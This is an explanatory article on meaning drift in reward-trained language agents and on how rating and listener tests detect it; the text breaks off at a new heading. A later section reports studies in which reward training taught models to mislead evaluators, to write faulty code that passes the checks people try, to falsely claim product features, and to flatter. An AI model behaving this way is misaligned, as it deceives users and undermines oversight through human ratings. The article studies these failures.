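# Human tests for detecting meaning drift in machine-generated messages

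## What meaning drift is and what a test of it must measure

Meaning drift is a change in what artificial agents' messages mean. It can happen when developers first train the agents on text that people wrote, so that they communicate in a human language, and then reward them only for completing a task. The messages may still look like ordinary language while the agents come to use them in ways that a person would not understand. Researchers often use the wider term language drift, which also covers messages that stop looking like language at all. Drift is a practical problem for anyone who works with such agents or supervises them by reading their messages.

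Suppose two boxes stand near a door, one with a red label and one with a blue label. One agent, the speaker, knows that the red box is the right one and sends a message to a listener, which may be a person or another model. The listener then opens a box. The message "the box near the door" is good English and true of the red box, but it is also true of the blue box, so a person can only guess. A listener trained alongside this speaker may still open the red box every time, because the phrase became associated with red during their training.

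The scene is a small referential game, the standard experiment in this field. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the research, traces the game to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. The speaker describes a target object, and the listener must pick it out from a set that also contains other objects, called distractors. Here the red box is the target and the blue box is the only distractor. Both agents receive a reward when the listener picks correctly.

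### How drift arises

A speaker of this kind is usually trained in two stages. In the first, it imitates human text, such as picture captions, and each word it produces is scored against what a person wrote. In the second, it plays the game and is scored only on the outcome. Training then makes any message that led to success more likely, so it reinforces "the box near the door" as much as "the box with the red label" if the partner opened the red-labeled box.

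Meaning can then drift by chance. If the speaker happens to use the door phrase slightly more often for red boxes, a partner that is learning at the same time will become more likely to choose red when it receives the phrase. The phrase then earns more reward when the target is red, so the speaker uses it for red even more often. After enough rounds, the pair has a private convention that no person helped to create.

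Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured drift in a translation game, where they could check every message against a correct translation. Earlier work, notably *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), had trained negotiating agents to pursue their goals, but a negotiation has no correct wording to check a message against. In the translation game, one agent translated a French sentence into English and a second agent translated that English into German. Both had first learned from ordinary translations. The researchers then trained them together on picture captions and rewarded the French-to-English agent according to the probability its partner assigned to the correct German sentence. They kept human English versions of the captions out of the training and used them only to measure drift.

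The researchers measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The German output improved from 16.30 to 24.51, while the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. When the researchers froze the first agent and let only its partner adapt, the German still reached 22.37, so most of the gain did not depend on the drift. Some of the damage to the English was repetition, with messages ending in strings like "table table table", and some was a change of meaning. Among 35 captions whose human English version contained the word "child", one pair of agents used "punk" 15 times in its messages, although nothing in the training data connected the two words. In the examples that the paper prints, the German side still produced "kind", the German for child.

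Lee and colleagues also tried to keep the agents' English from drifting. Adding a reward for fluency, as measured by a language model trained on Wikipedia articles, brought the English score back to 21.63. A further reward for messages that fitted the picture raised it to 23.65. With the fluency reward alone, the agents wrote English that was slightly more probable under the language model than with both rewards, but less similar to the human versions. A developer who measures only fluency may therefore miss a loss of meaning. All of these measurements were automatic, and the paper reports no test with people.

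A private convention can form even when only the speaker is learning. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) trained speakers with a listener that had learned from human-style descriptions of coloured shapes and then stayed unchanged. With a vocabulary of about 51,000 word pieces, the speakers succeeded in 94% of new games with that listener, but in only 36% with another listener trained separately on the same kind of descriptions. Blind guessing among the three pictures would give 33%. The researchers attributed the failure to overconfidence in the first listener, which gave firm answers to strings unlike anything in its training, and the speakers settled on strings that happened to draw the right answer.

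These were small systems by present standards, and the more recent evidence concerns large language models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only if the final answer is correct. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E<sub>x</sub> [ D<sub>KL</sub>( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write in response, and D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution fits another. The value is zero when the model matches human writing, and it grows without limit as the model gives vanishing probability to things that people would write. Sullivan and Koller proved that training on such a reward sets no upper bound on this quantity: for any level of drift one cares to name,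 some course of training exceeds it without the expected reward ever falling. Training by imitation of a fixed body of text does impose a finite bound. The reason is simple enough. The reward depends on the probability of the right answer, added up over every possible piece of reasoning that might come before it, so the reasoning itself can change into anything that still leads there.

A message to a partner occupies much the same position between the input and the rewarded outcome, but the proof does not cover that case. It also does not show that drift must become large in practice. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems. The reasoning of two was harder for other models to follow after reward training than after imitation, while the third, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference. No people were used as readers. For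 the two that drifted, separate training runs from the same starting point also produced reasoning that was harder for models from the other runs to follow, which suggests that each run had drifted differently.

Reward training allows meaning drift but does not always cause it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a speaker to produce short, successful messages, and human listeners followed them better as each 20-trial game went on. Finding out whether a particular speaker has drifted therefore requires testing it.

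### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The usual division of drift into three kinds comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), which introduced it while comparing how well model and human listeners understood the same speakers.

Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar compared with human language. Instead of "open the red box", a speaker might send "box box red red label door door".

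Semantic drift is a mismatch between what the words literally say and the thing they describe. The speaker might describe the same red box as "the box with the blue label" because the speaker and listener have swapped "red" and "blue". The message is grammatical but false. One real system used "punk" for "child".

Pragmatic drift is a gap between a person's interpretation of a message and the one the speaker relies on. It can occur even when the message is fluent and true, as with "the box near the door".

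| Message sent for the red box | Kind of drift | True of the red box? | What a person would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the box with the red label" | none | yes | open the red box |
| "box box red red label door door" | structural | yes, so far as one can parse it | open the red box, after some puzzling |
| "the box with the blue label" | semantic | no | open the blue box |
| "the box near the door" | pragmatic | yes | guess |

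In every row the trained partner opens the red box.

In the last case, even a thoughtful person can only guess, although people often resolve vague messages by considering what else the speaker could have said. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) gives an example in which a speaker asks for something red while a red circle and a red square are both in view. A listener who reasons about the alternatives will choose the circle, because "square" would have been a more informative way to ask for the other red object. This reasoning doesn't help with the boxes, because a speaker who wanted either one could have mentioned its label, and the door phrase favours neither. The partner can tell which box is meant only because of its training history, to which a person has no access.

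The literature uses these labels less consistently than the table does. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) defines semantic drift as the use of messages in ways inconsistent with their original meanings in natural language, which arguably covers the door phrase as well. Wang and colleagues apply the term to speakers whose output had almost no words in common with descriptions of shapes, which would also count as structural drift here. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) uses it for the distance between the colour vocabulary agents end up with and the human one they first learned. Two studies that both report a fall in semantic drift may therefore have measured quite different things.

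### What a test has to compare

For any message, a test can compare what the speaker meant, what its trained partner understood, and what a person understands. In a referential game, what the speaker meant is the target the experimenter assigned to it, and what a listener understood is the candidate the listener picked, so the comparison doesn't require speculation about what goes on inside an agent.

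*Translating Neuralese* (2017) defines the meaning of a message more exactly, as the belief it produces in a listener, expressed as a set of probabilities. On receiving "the box near the door", the trained partner gives the red box a probability close to 1, while a person gives each box one half. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between those beliefs is about one bit, the information in the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The difference is the colour of the label, which the private convention conveys but the English words do not.

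Meaning drift is suggested when the partner succeeds on messages where people fail. The training reward reflects only whether the partner's choice matched the target, so it can be perfect even when a person can only guess. A rising success rate during training is therefore no evidence that the messages still mean what they appear to mean. A person's failure alone does not prove drift either, since the speaker may describe things badly or the candidates may be hard to tell apart.

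Even that pattern must be interpreted with care, because models that were never jointly trained on a reward can still understand one another better than people understand them. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe ambiguous geometric figures to each other over 50 rounds. Two copies of the language model GPT-5 reached 99% accuracy and two people reached 93%, but a person paired with GPT-5 reached only about 70%. Because the partners took turns describing and choosing, the 70% reflects both people's failures to understand the model and the model's failures to understand people. The result is still good reason not to use success between models as a measure of what people would understand. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) accordingly evaluates its speakers separately with a model listener and with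 human listeners.

Much of the research on drift has nonetheless relied on automatic scores, as Brandizzi's review shows. A likelihood metric measures the probability that a language model assigns to the message, in some versions given a picture of the target. A reference-overlap metric, such as BLEU, measures how many words or phrases the message shares with examples that people wrote for the same target. Neither metric measures what a person understands, because neither uses a person's interpretation or choice.

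In their common forms, these scores do not account for the distractors either. If someone removed the blue box from the room, "the box near the door" would keep the same score, but a person's chance of opening the right box would rise from one half to certainty.

Researchers use two main kinds of human test to find out how people interpret a message. In a rating test, people judge messages by placing them on a scale, comparing them or marking their errors. In a listener test, people act on the messages, for instance by choosing which box to open, and researchers score how often they succeed.

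## How rating tests work and what raters can see

A researcher setting up a rating test must decide which messages to test, what to show beside each one, what to ask, how raters may answer, whose answers to keep and how to combine the scores. For meaning drift, what to show matters most, because raters cannot notice a mismatch between a message and something they never see.

### Choosing the messages and what raters see

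Scores are hard to interpret without a comparison, so a researcher looking for drift can have raters score messages that the speaker produced for the same targets before and after reward training. Raters should see the messages in mixed order, without knowing whether each one came from before or after training. Including messages that people wrote for those targets shows how highly these raters score a good description.

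The sample also has to contain situations where drift would matter. "The box near the door" is a good message in a room with only one box. If most of the sampled rooms are like that, the average score will stay high even if the speaker uses the phrase every time there are two boxes.

Raters may then see the message alone, the message with the target, or the message with both the target and the distractors. They may also see all three along with what the speaker meant or what its partner did. The following example assumes the same red and blue boxes as before and a careful rater who checks the message against everything in view.

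A rater who sees only the message can judge only its language. The rater gives "Box box red red label door door" a low mark. "The box with the blue label" gets full marks even though the speaker was describing a box with a red label, because the rater can't see the box. This test can detect structural drift but not semantic or pragmatic drift.

Once the rater can see the red box too, they can tell that the message about a blue label is false, so the test can detect semantic drift. But even a careful rater would still give full marks to "The box near the door", because it is grammatical and the red box is near the door. A speaker could therefore get a perfect average on this test even if people always had to guess which object it meant.

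Adding the blue box to the picture lets the rater see that the phrase fits both boxes. But the rater knows which box is the target and has to imagine not knowing. Suppose both boxes are near the door, with the red one a few steps behind the blue one. A person who received the message would probably open the nearer, blue box. A rater who knows the red box is the target may overlook this and accept the phrase as a fair description.

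The rater also can't tell yet whether the two agents share a private convention or the speaker just describes things badly. To tell, the rater needs to know which box the trained partner chose. One correct choice is weak evidence, since a guessing partner would be right half the time, but a guessing partner would get ten out of ten only about once in a thousand tries. The researcher would still have to check that the partner doesn't open red boxes whatever the message. The partner's choice also helps explain the false message. If the partner opens the red box after receiving "the box with the blue label", the agents have probably swapped the two words. If it opens the blue box, the speaker may have made a mistake.

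Knowing that a message worked could make raters more generous, so it is safer to collect their marks first and reveal the partner's choice afterwards. The table gives the marks a careful rater should award. They follow from the logic of the example and are not experimental results.

| What the rater sees | "box box red red label door door" (structural) | "the box with the blue label" (semantic) | "the box near the door" (pragmatic) |
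|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | low | full | full |
| Message and target | low | low | full |
| Message, target and distractors | low | low | low, if the question is whether a listener could choose correctly |
| All of these and the partner's choices | low | low, with evidence of a shared convention | low, with evidence of a shared convention |

### The question and the form of the answer

Showing raters the blue box helps only if the question requires them to consider it. A rater who can see both boxes should answer yes when asked whether "the box near the door" describes the red box accurately, but no when asked whether someone who did not know which box was meant could identify it from the message.

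Published studies often don't make clear what the researchers asked raters. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers on computer-generated text, published between 2000 and 2019, that included a human evaluation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of 204 differently named qualities, which the reviewers reduced to 71 that they judged distinct. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, some of which covered the text's content as well as its grammar. The papers did not define the quality in 279 of the evaluations and did not give the question in 311. The figure of 71 depends on the reviewers' judgement, and they often disagreed, partly because the papers gave so little detail.

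Howcroft and colleagues also found fifty questions that asked about several qualities at once. A question such as "Is this message clear and grammatical?" has no single right answer for a message that is grammatical but ambiguous, so two raters may score it differently even though they agree about both qualities.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Reporting is still vague, at least for automatic metrics. In 50 papers that the researchers checked by hand, at most 36% of the mentions of a metric stated which quality it was supposed to measure. The share of papers using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share using a language model as a judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

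The answers available to raters also affect their ratings. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who checked sentences for factual errors could choose "Can't Confidently Assess" or skip the sentence. In a drift test, a rater who sees only "the box with the blue label" could use a similar option to report that they can't judge whether the message is true. Without that option, the rater may give it full marks by default.

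The most familiar format is a numerical scale, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. One rater chose the extreme scores 10% of the time and another 81%. A difference between two messages' scores may therefore reflect only who rated them.

Paired comparison, in which raters say which of two items is better, avoids this problem. Raters in that study agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The same was true of the eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), who judged how well captions fitted pictures. But a comparison only ranks the messages, so the better of two may still be useless. Raters may even prefer the message that conveys the intended meaning less well. Most people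 would presumably prefer "the box near the door" to "box box red red label door door", although only the second would lead them to the red box.

Raters can also mark errors in the text. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a method for judging translations, they highlight the faulty words, grade how serious each error is and then give an overall score. The method was 32% faster and produced higher agreement than an established one in which trained experts also classify every error. The marks worked less well without the overall score. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), raters marked two translations side by side. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass over existing marks improved them, even when experts did the marking.

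If raters marked the errors in a message, a researcher could see exactly which word had changed its meaning, as when a speaker writes "punk" for "child". Ambiguity is harder to mark. The phrase "the box near the door" is ambiguous because it omits the box's label, even though every word in it is correct, so raters also need a way to mark omissions.

### Screening raters and combining their scores

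Researchers screen raters to remove people who answer without reading. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted only people with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%. They still rejected 445 participants, nearly a fifth of the total, for reasons such as giving explanations that were vague, copied from the text or inconsistent with the rating. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, planted answers that a model had written for a different request. Raters scored these below the genuine answer beside them more than 97% of the time.

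A check used to screen raters must require the skill that the test depends on. Anyone can reject "box box red red label door door" without looking at the boxes, so passing that check doesn't show whether a rater compares messages with the scene. A fluent but false message would be a better check, and so would an ambiguous one if raters can see the distractors. However, stricter checks make the results less representative of what ordinary readers would notice.

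Screening raters can also change the result substantially. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing sets of human judgements. This reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions about harm are probably less stable than judgements about whether a phrase fits two boxes, but a researcher should still settle the screening rule before seeing the scores.

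The last step is to combine the remaining ratings, usually by taking an average or a majority vote. Both can hide drift. If five of ten raters notice that the door phrase fits both boxes and give it 1, while the other five give it 5, the average is 3, the same as for a message that everyone found mediocre. If only three notice, a majority vote removes their objection. One way to recover it is to ask raters for their reasons and read those given for the lowest scores.

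### What raters notice and what they miss

The two-box example assumes an ideally careful rater. To find out what untrained people attend to, Clark and colleagues asked 780 people whether a person or a machine had written each of five short stories, news articles or recipes. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and 49.9% when it was the more capable GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers also classified the reasons in 150 of the GPT-3 group's explanations. About 47% concerned form, such as spelling and style, and only 25% concerned content.

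Short training helped a little. Another 1,170 people received extra instructions, practice examples with explanations, or pairs of human and machine texts to compare. The practice examples worked best, but they raised accuracy only to 55%, even though half of the reasons people then gave concerned content, which is a better basis for judging.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested again whether people can tell machine-written articles from human ones, this time with newer models, including GPT-4o and o1-pro. Four people who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five people who often used such models for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only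 one of 300 articles.

Recognising a machine's style is a different skill from noticing a change of meaning. The successful raters relied heavily on formulaic structure and words that language models overuse, and a message such as "the box near the door" has neither. The results are more useful as a warning that people without relevant experience tend to judge text by its surface features and may feel confident when they do.

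Style can also affect judgements of truth. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer requests either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and compared those marks with their own careful annotation of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own marks are not a perfect standard, but the result gives some reason to expect that a speaker will seem more accurate if it becomes more emphatic during training.

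Raters correctly marked the planted mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the genuine answers, even though neither fault depends on the request. Noticing one obvious defect apparently led them to rate the answer's other qualities lower too. In a drift test, raters might therefore give a true message a low score for truth because its grammar is broken, and structural drift would be mistaken for semantic drift.

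### Rating agents trained on a reward

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) applied a rating test to bargaining agents, the kind in which researchers had first noticed drift. The agents negotiated over second-hand goods from Craigslist. All of them first learned from human conversations, and some then received a reward for a good price, a fair price or a long conversation. Hired workers chatted with either an agent or another person, then answered the question "Do you think your partner demonstrated reasonable human behavior?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("definitely").

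Human partners scored 4.3. An agent that composed its messages word by word scored 3.0 after imitation alone, but only 1.7 to 1.9 after reward training, depending on the reward. Reward training had made it repetitive, and under each reward its three most frequent sentences made up at least 81.6% of its output. He and colleagues also built a modular agent, in which the reward affected only the choice of bargaining move and the wording came from sentences that people had written. It scored between 2.8 and 3.0 after the same training.

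The ratings clearly reflected the collapse into repetition, but they offer little evidence about meaning. The question covered everything the partner did, including how it bargained. The modular agent with the price reward refused to compromise, which frustrated many people, so its score of 2.8 may reflect its bargaining as much as its language. In a second game, where players divided up hats, books and balls, the word-by-word agent with the fairness reward scored a respectable 3.2. Most of its offers were reasonable and its partners accepted them quickly, so they had few chances to notice whether it used any words unusually.

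The raters, who were also the chat partners, could not see the intended meaning of an agent's messages. The modular agent did record it, as the move it chose before writing a sentence, such as propose(price=150). A rater shown the move beside the finished sentence could have checked whether the words conveyed the offer. That check would have used the fullest of the four viewing conditions in a real system, but the study did not include it.

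### When approval is itself the reward

Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training then rewards answers in proportion to the predicted approval. If the raters see only the red box, "the box near the door" gets as much approval as "the box with the red label". This training would tend to remove only the faults that raters can see.

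Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether human approval matches correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests instead of using people's judgments directly. They chose these tests because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way.

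| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; human judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so they were not careless. The models had become better at inventing or selecting evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to try. Models rewarded for actual correctness misled evaluators far less often. In the question task, evaluators had everything they needed on the screen to expose a wrong answer, but three minutes was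 too short to check a passage of about 5,000 word pieces. The information shown to raters therefore limits which errors they can detect, but does not ensure that they detect them.

These were small models, and their outputs were arguments and programs. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case closer to the missing blue box. Its shopping assistant had information about each product's features, while the customer could see only the price. After the assistant was trained for customer satisfaction, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. But when a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed the product had it in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8% before training. When the assistant had no information about the feature, it made the same claim in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%.

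The assistant also made more true but misleading statements. For example, GPT-4o-mini, a different model in the study, praised a fund's past returns without mentioning the high risks. The shopping assistant's misleading statements also became more harmful, and the associated loss in the value of customers' choices nearly doubled. The exact amounts are uncertain because a language model did the labelling and people agreed poorly about which statements counted as misleading. Misleading by omission works only if people understand the words in the usual way, so it is not a private convention. But a rater who checks such a statement for grammar and truth will pass it, just as a rater who cannot see the blue box will pass "the box near the door".

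In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) connects this episode with earlier evidence that human judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If a model has learned from people's ratings, high ratings from similar people who see the same information are weak evidence that its messages mean what they appear to mean. A more independent test would use raters who can see more than the original raters could, or who have more time to check.

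## How listener tests work, from message to score

Listeners don't know which box is the target, so if a message such as "the box near the door" is ambiguous, some of them will open the wrong one. Raters who can see the target have to imagine not knowing which box it is.

### From a frozen message to a recorded action

The researcher first has the speaker describe a set of targets and saves its messages, so that every listener receives the same words. A live speaker might rephrase when the listener seemed confused, and a listener who could ask questions might get the missing detail by asking. Either would make it hard to tell what the original wording conveyed. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ruled out questions for this reason when they tested robots' requests for help in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*. Saving the messages also lets the researcher give the same wording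 to people and to the joint listener, the model trained alongside the speaker.

Listeners should not know whether a person or a machine wrote a message, because knowing can change how they interpret it. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed Mandarin speakers short dialogues. In one, someone who had eaten fried chicken all day was told, "You ate so healthily!" Thirty participants believed that a person had written the replies, and 29 believed that an AI companion had. Both groups saw the same replies. Those who believed a person had written them classed them as irony 842 times and attributed them to misunderstanding 177 times, compared with 634 and 455 times for those who believed an AI had.

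Concealment doesn't always work. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, told 15 people that their partner was another person when it was a language model, and only nine believed it. A researcher should therefore ask listeners afterwards who they thought had written the messages. Another option is to attribute every message to an AI, since people who use an agent will normally know that it is a machine. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* presented its model speakers as robots of different colours, which told listeners that the speakers were machines but not which model each one was. For a fair comparison, all the messages need the same attribution.

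The listener then sees the candidates in random order, with the target unmarked. People who can't tell which box is meant may open the closer one, so swapping the boxes' positions in half of the trials keeps this habit from favouring the target. People also need the same information as the joint listener. If only the joint listener had a floor plan, people might fail even though the words had kept their ordinary meaning.

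Finally, the researcher compares what the listener did with the target the speaker had to describe. The basic score is whether the listener acted correctly. Listeners may also report how sure they were of each candidate, which allows a finer score.

### What listeners are asked to do

In the simplest task, the listener chooses among candidates. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) gave each listener a caption and ten photographs, and asked which photograph the caption was meant for. This test is easy to score, and a blind guess has a one in ten chance of being right. Its weakness is that listeners can make only the mistakes that the wrong options chosen by the researcher allow.

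A listener test can ask people to click on an image instead of choosing from a list of candidates. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, a synthetic voice read out a description of something in a photograph, and listeners clicked where they thought it was. Anything else in the photograph could act as a distractor. A click was correct if it fell inside a box around the target, and a description succeeded if at least two of three listeners clicked correctly. Human-written descriptions succeeded 92.5% of the time.

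One speaker model in the study was trained on a model listener's guesses and rewarded for each word that brought the guess closer to the target. When another model acted as the listener, this speaker ranked second of nine on a combined measure of success and brevity. With human listeners it succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the same model before training. The researchers inferred that some of its behaviour was less intelligible to people. Its messages had also shrunk from about 15 words to four, so part of the drop may come from missing detail rather than from the model using words in its own way.

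The researchers also measured how long listeners took to find the target. Two speakers had almost the same success rate, 85% and 86%, but listeners needed 11.3 seconds with one and 8.8 with the other. They needed 3.9 seconds with descriptions written by people. Timing began when the voice started, so much of the difference is the time it takes to hear a longer message.

When a message conveys something no picture can show, the listener can answer questions about it instead. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), a speaker summarised a passage and a listener answered a question about the passage using only the summary. The score was the answer's overlap with a known correct one. The listener was a model, but people can do the same task. *ReLay* (2026) tested people's understanding of plain-language research summaries this way. GPT-4o drafted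 ten questions for each research abstract, all answerable from the summary, and three medical annotators selected four of them. Human readers may already know the answers, which a researcher can measure by giving the same questions to people who have not seen the summary.

Having listeners carry out a request is the test closest to practical use. In the study by Ekpo and colleagues, people played a browser game in which a robot had failed and asked for help. They had to drive it to a hidden goal, connect two of its parts, fetch an object, or find the robot and then connect its parts. The game scored success by the final state of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each wrote one request for each of eight scenes, giving 24 fixed requests. Seventy people completed eight trials each, 560 in total.

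Half of these listeners were "experts", which meant only that the game showed them reference information such as the names of the robot's parts. The "novices" did the same tasks without it. Experts succeeded in 73.9% of trials and novices in 57.5%.

### Calculating the score

A raw success rate is hard to interpret by itself. Getting 70% right is unimpressive with two candidates, where guessing gives 50%, but much better with ten. People also misunderstand each other sometimes, so even a perfectly ordinary message will not always succeed. A normalised score corrects for both:

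score = (a − 1/k) / (c − 1/k),

where a is the success rate with the speaker's messages, k is the number of candidates, and c is the success rate when people act on messages that other people wrote. A score of 0 means that listeners did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they did as well as with a human speaker. If a is 0.70, k is 4 and c is 0.95, the score is (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64.

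If listeners understand a share p of the messages and guess blindly on the rest, their success rate with k candidates is p + (1 − p)/k. With four candidates, a rate of 70% then means they understood 60% of the speaker's messages, and a rate of 95% means they understood about 93% of the human ones. The normalised score is the ratio of those two shares.

The score can also be negative, as the two boxes show. We assume people always succeed with human messages in this game, so c is 1.

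| Message sent for the red box | Success rate | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| "the box with the red label" | 100% | 1 |
| "the box near the door" | 50% | 0 |
| "the box with the blue label" | 0% | −1 |

A negative score means the words lead people to the wrong object, as they would if the agents had swapped "red" and "blue". An average can hide this, because a speaker that used correct labels half the time and swapped them the other half would score 0 overall, the same as one whose every message was ambiguous. Researchers should also look at the scores of individual messages or message types.

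The ceiling c must be measured with the same targets, the same distractors and similar listeners. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,000 games with human listeners for each speaker in their photograph task, and measured the ceiling in 400 games between two people. They compared several ways of training agents on human captions and a game reward. The speakers trained with a growing and varied population of partners came closest to the human pairs. They measured a speaker's pragmatic drift as the gap between its score and the ceiling.

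That distance also includes ordinary mistakes. In one example, a speaker described a black bear walking into a road as "A black dog crossing the road with cars", which the researchers attributed to imperfect vision. They also tried each human message on five listeners and discarded it unless at least four of the games ended the same way. They then discarded messages that differed too much from an existing caption. Ambiguous messages tend to produce mixed results, so the first filter probably removed many of them and raised the ceiling. However, the human speakers saw only the target. If they had also seen the distractors, they could have written more precise messages, and the ceiling might have been higher still.

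A normalised score can be above 1, because listeners sometimes do better with a model's messages than with human ones. In all four robot tasks, novices did better with the models' requests than earlier novices had done with requests that people wrote. When connecting parts, for example, they succeeded about 63% of the time with the models' requests and 46% with the human ones. Ekpo and colleagues collected the two sets of results separately, so the difference may not be due to the wording.

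The lower limit is just as important, and it is not always 1/k. When listeners click on a picture, the chance that a blind click hits the target is about equal to the target's share of the picture's area. Listeners who must carry out a request may succeed by exploring, and the best way to measure how often is to give some of them a message with no useful content. Ekpo and colleagues included the request "Help me" as a baseline in their analysis but never gave it to listeners, so we can't tell how much of the novices' 57.5% came from the requests and how much they would have worked out anyway.

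Combining listeners' answers by majority also changes the score. If each of three listeners has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. If each guesses blindly among four candidates, with a 25% chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. The formula above should therefore be used with individual answers. If a study reports only majorities, as the clicking study does, the ceiling and the lower limit must also be calculated for majorities.

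### The listener gap and its baseline

The normalised score measures only how well people understand a speaker. The listener gap compares people with the joint listener on the same messages, by subtracting the human listeners' success rate from the joint listener's. If the joint listener opens the right box 96% of the time and people do so 70% of the time, the gap is 26 percentage points.

A private convention would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in skill or knowledge. The joint listener may be better or worse than people at telling similar pictures apart. In the robot study, a 16-point gap in success rates arose without any drift. The experts and novices were all people and received identical requests, but the experts succeeded more often because only they had the reference information.

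The difference was much larger for some requests that people had written earlier in the same project. The robot parts had invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin". Requests that used only these names succeeded for 88.9% of experts and 7.3% of novices. When a request also described how the parts looked, novices succeeded 57.9% of the time. An invented name works much like a private convention, since it means something only to a listener who has learned it. But the writers used these names correctly, and the names had not changed meaning.

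To separate drift from such differences, the researcher can measure the gap twice, once with messages the speaker wrote before reward training and once with messages it wrote afterward. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Speaker's messages | Joint listener's success | People's success | Listener gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| After reward training | 96% | 70% | 26 points |

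The gap grew by 18 points, from 8 to 26. This growth is better evidence of drift than the final gap, because the joint listener already had an 8-point advantage before the reward training. If the gap had been 26 points both times, there would be little reason to suspect drift, although people might still find the messages hard to follow. The comparison works only if both tests use the same targets and distractors and equally capable people.

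It doesn't remove every difference in skill, because the joint listener usually learns during reward training too. It may have become better at recognising pictures, which would widen the gap even if the messages had kept their meaning. A researcher can check this by testing the joint listener on human messages before and after training. If its success rate on them rose by 4 points, general improvement could account for roughly 4 points of the 18-point gap. The remaining 14 would need another explanation, such as a convention between the two agents.

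Studies should report the two success rates alongside the gap. In the table, people's success fell by 10 points, so the messages became less useful to them. But the gap could grow even while people's success was rising, if the joint listener improved faster. That might still indicate a private convention, but the messages would be more useful to people than before.

The agents that Gupta and colleagues trained on reward alone could look excellent if no one measured how often people succeeded with their messages. In one setting, these agents were more successful with each other than agents trained by any other method, but their messages had a BLEU score of about zero.

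### How hard the distractors should be

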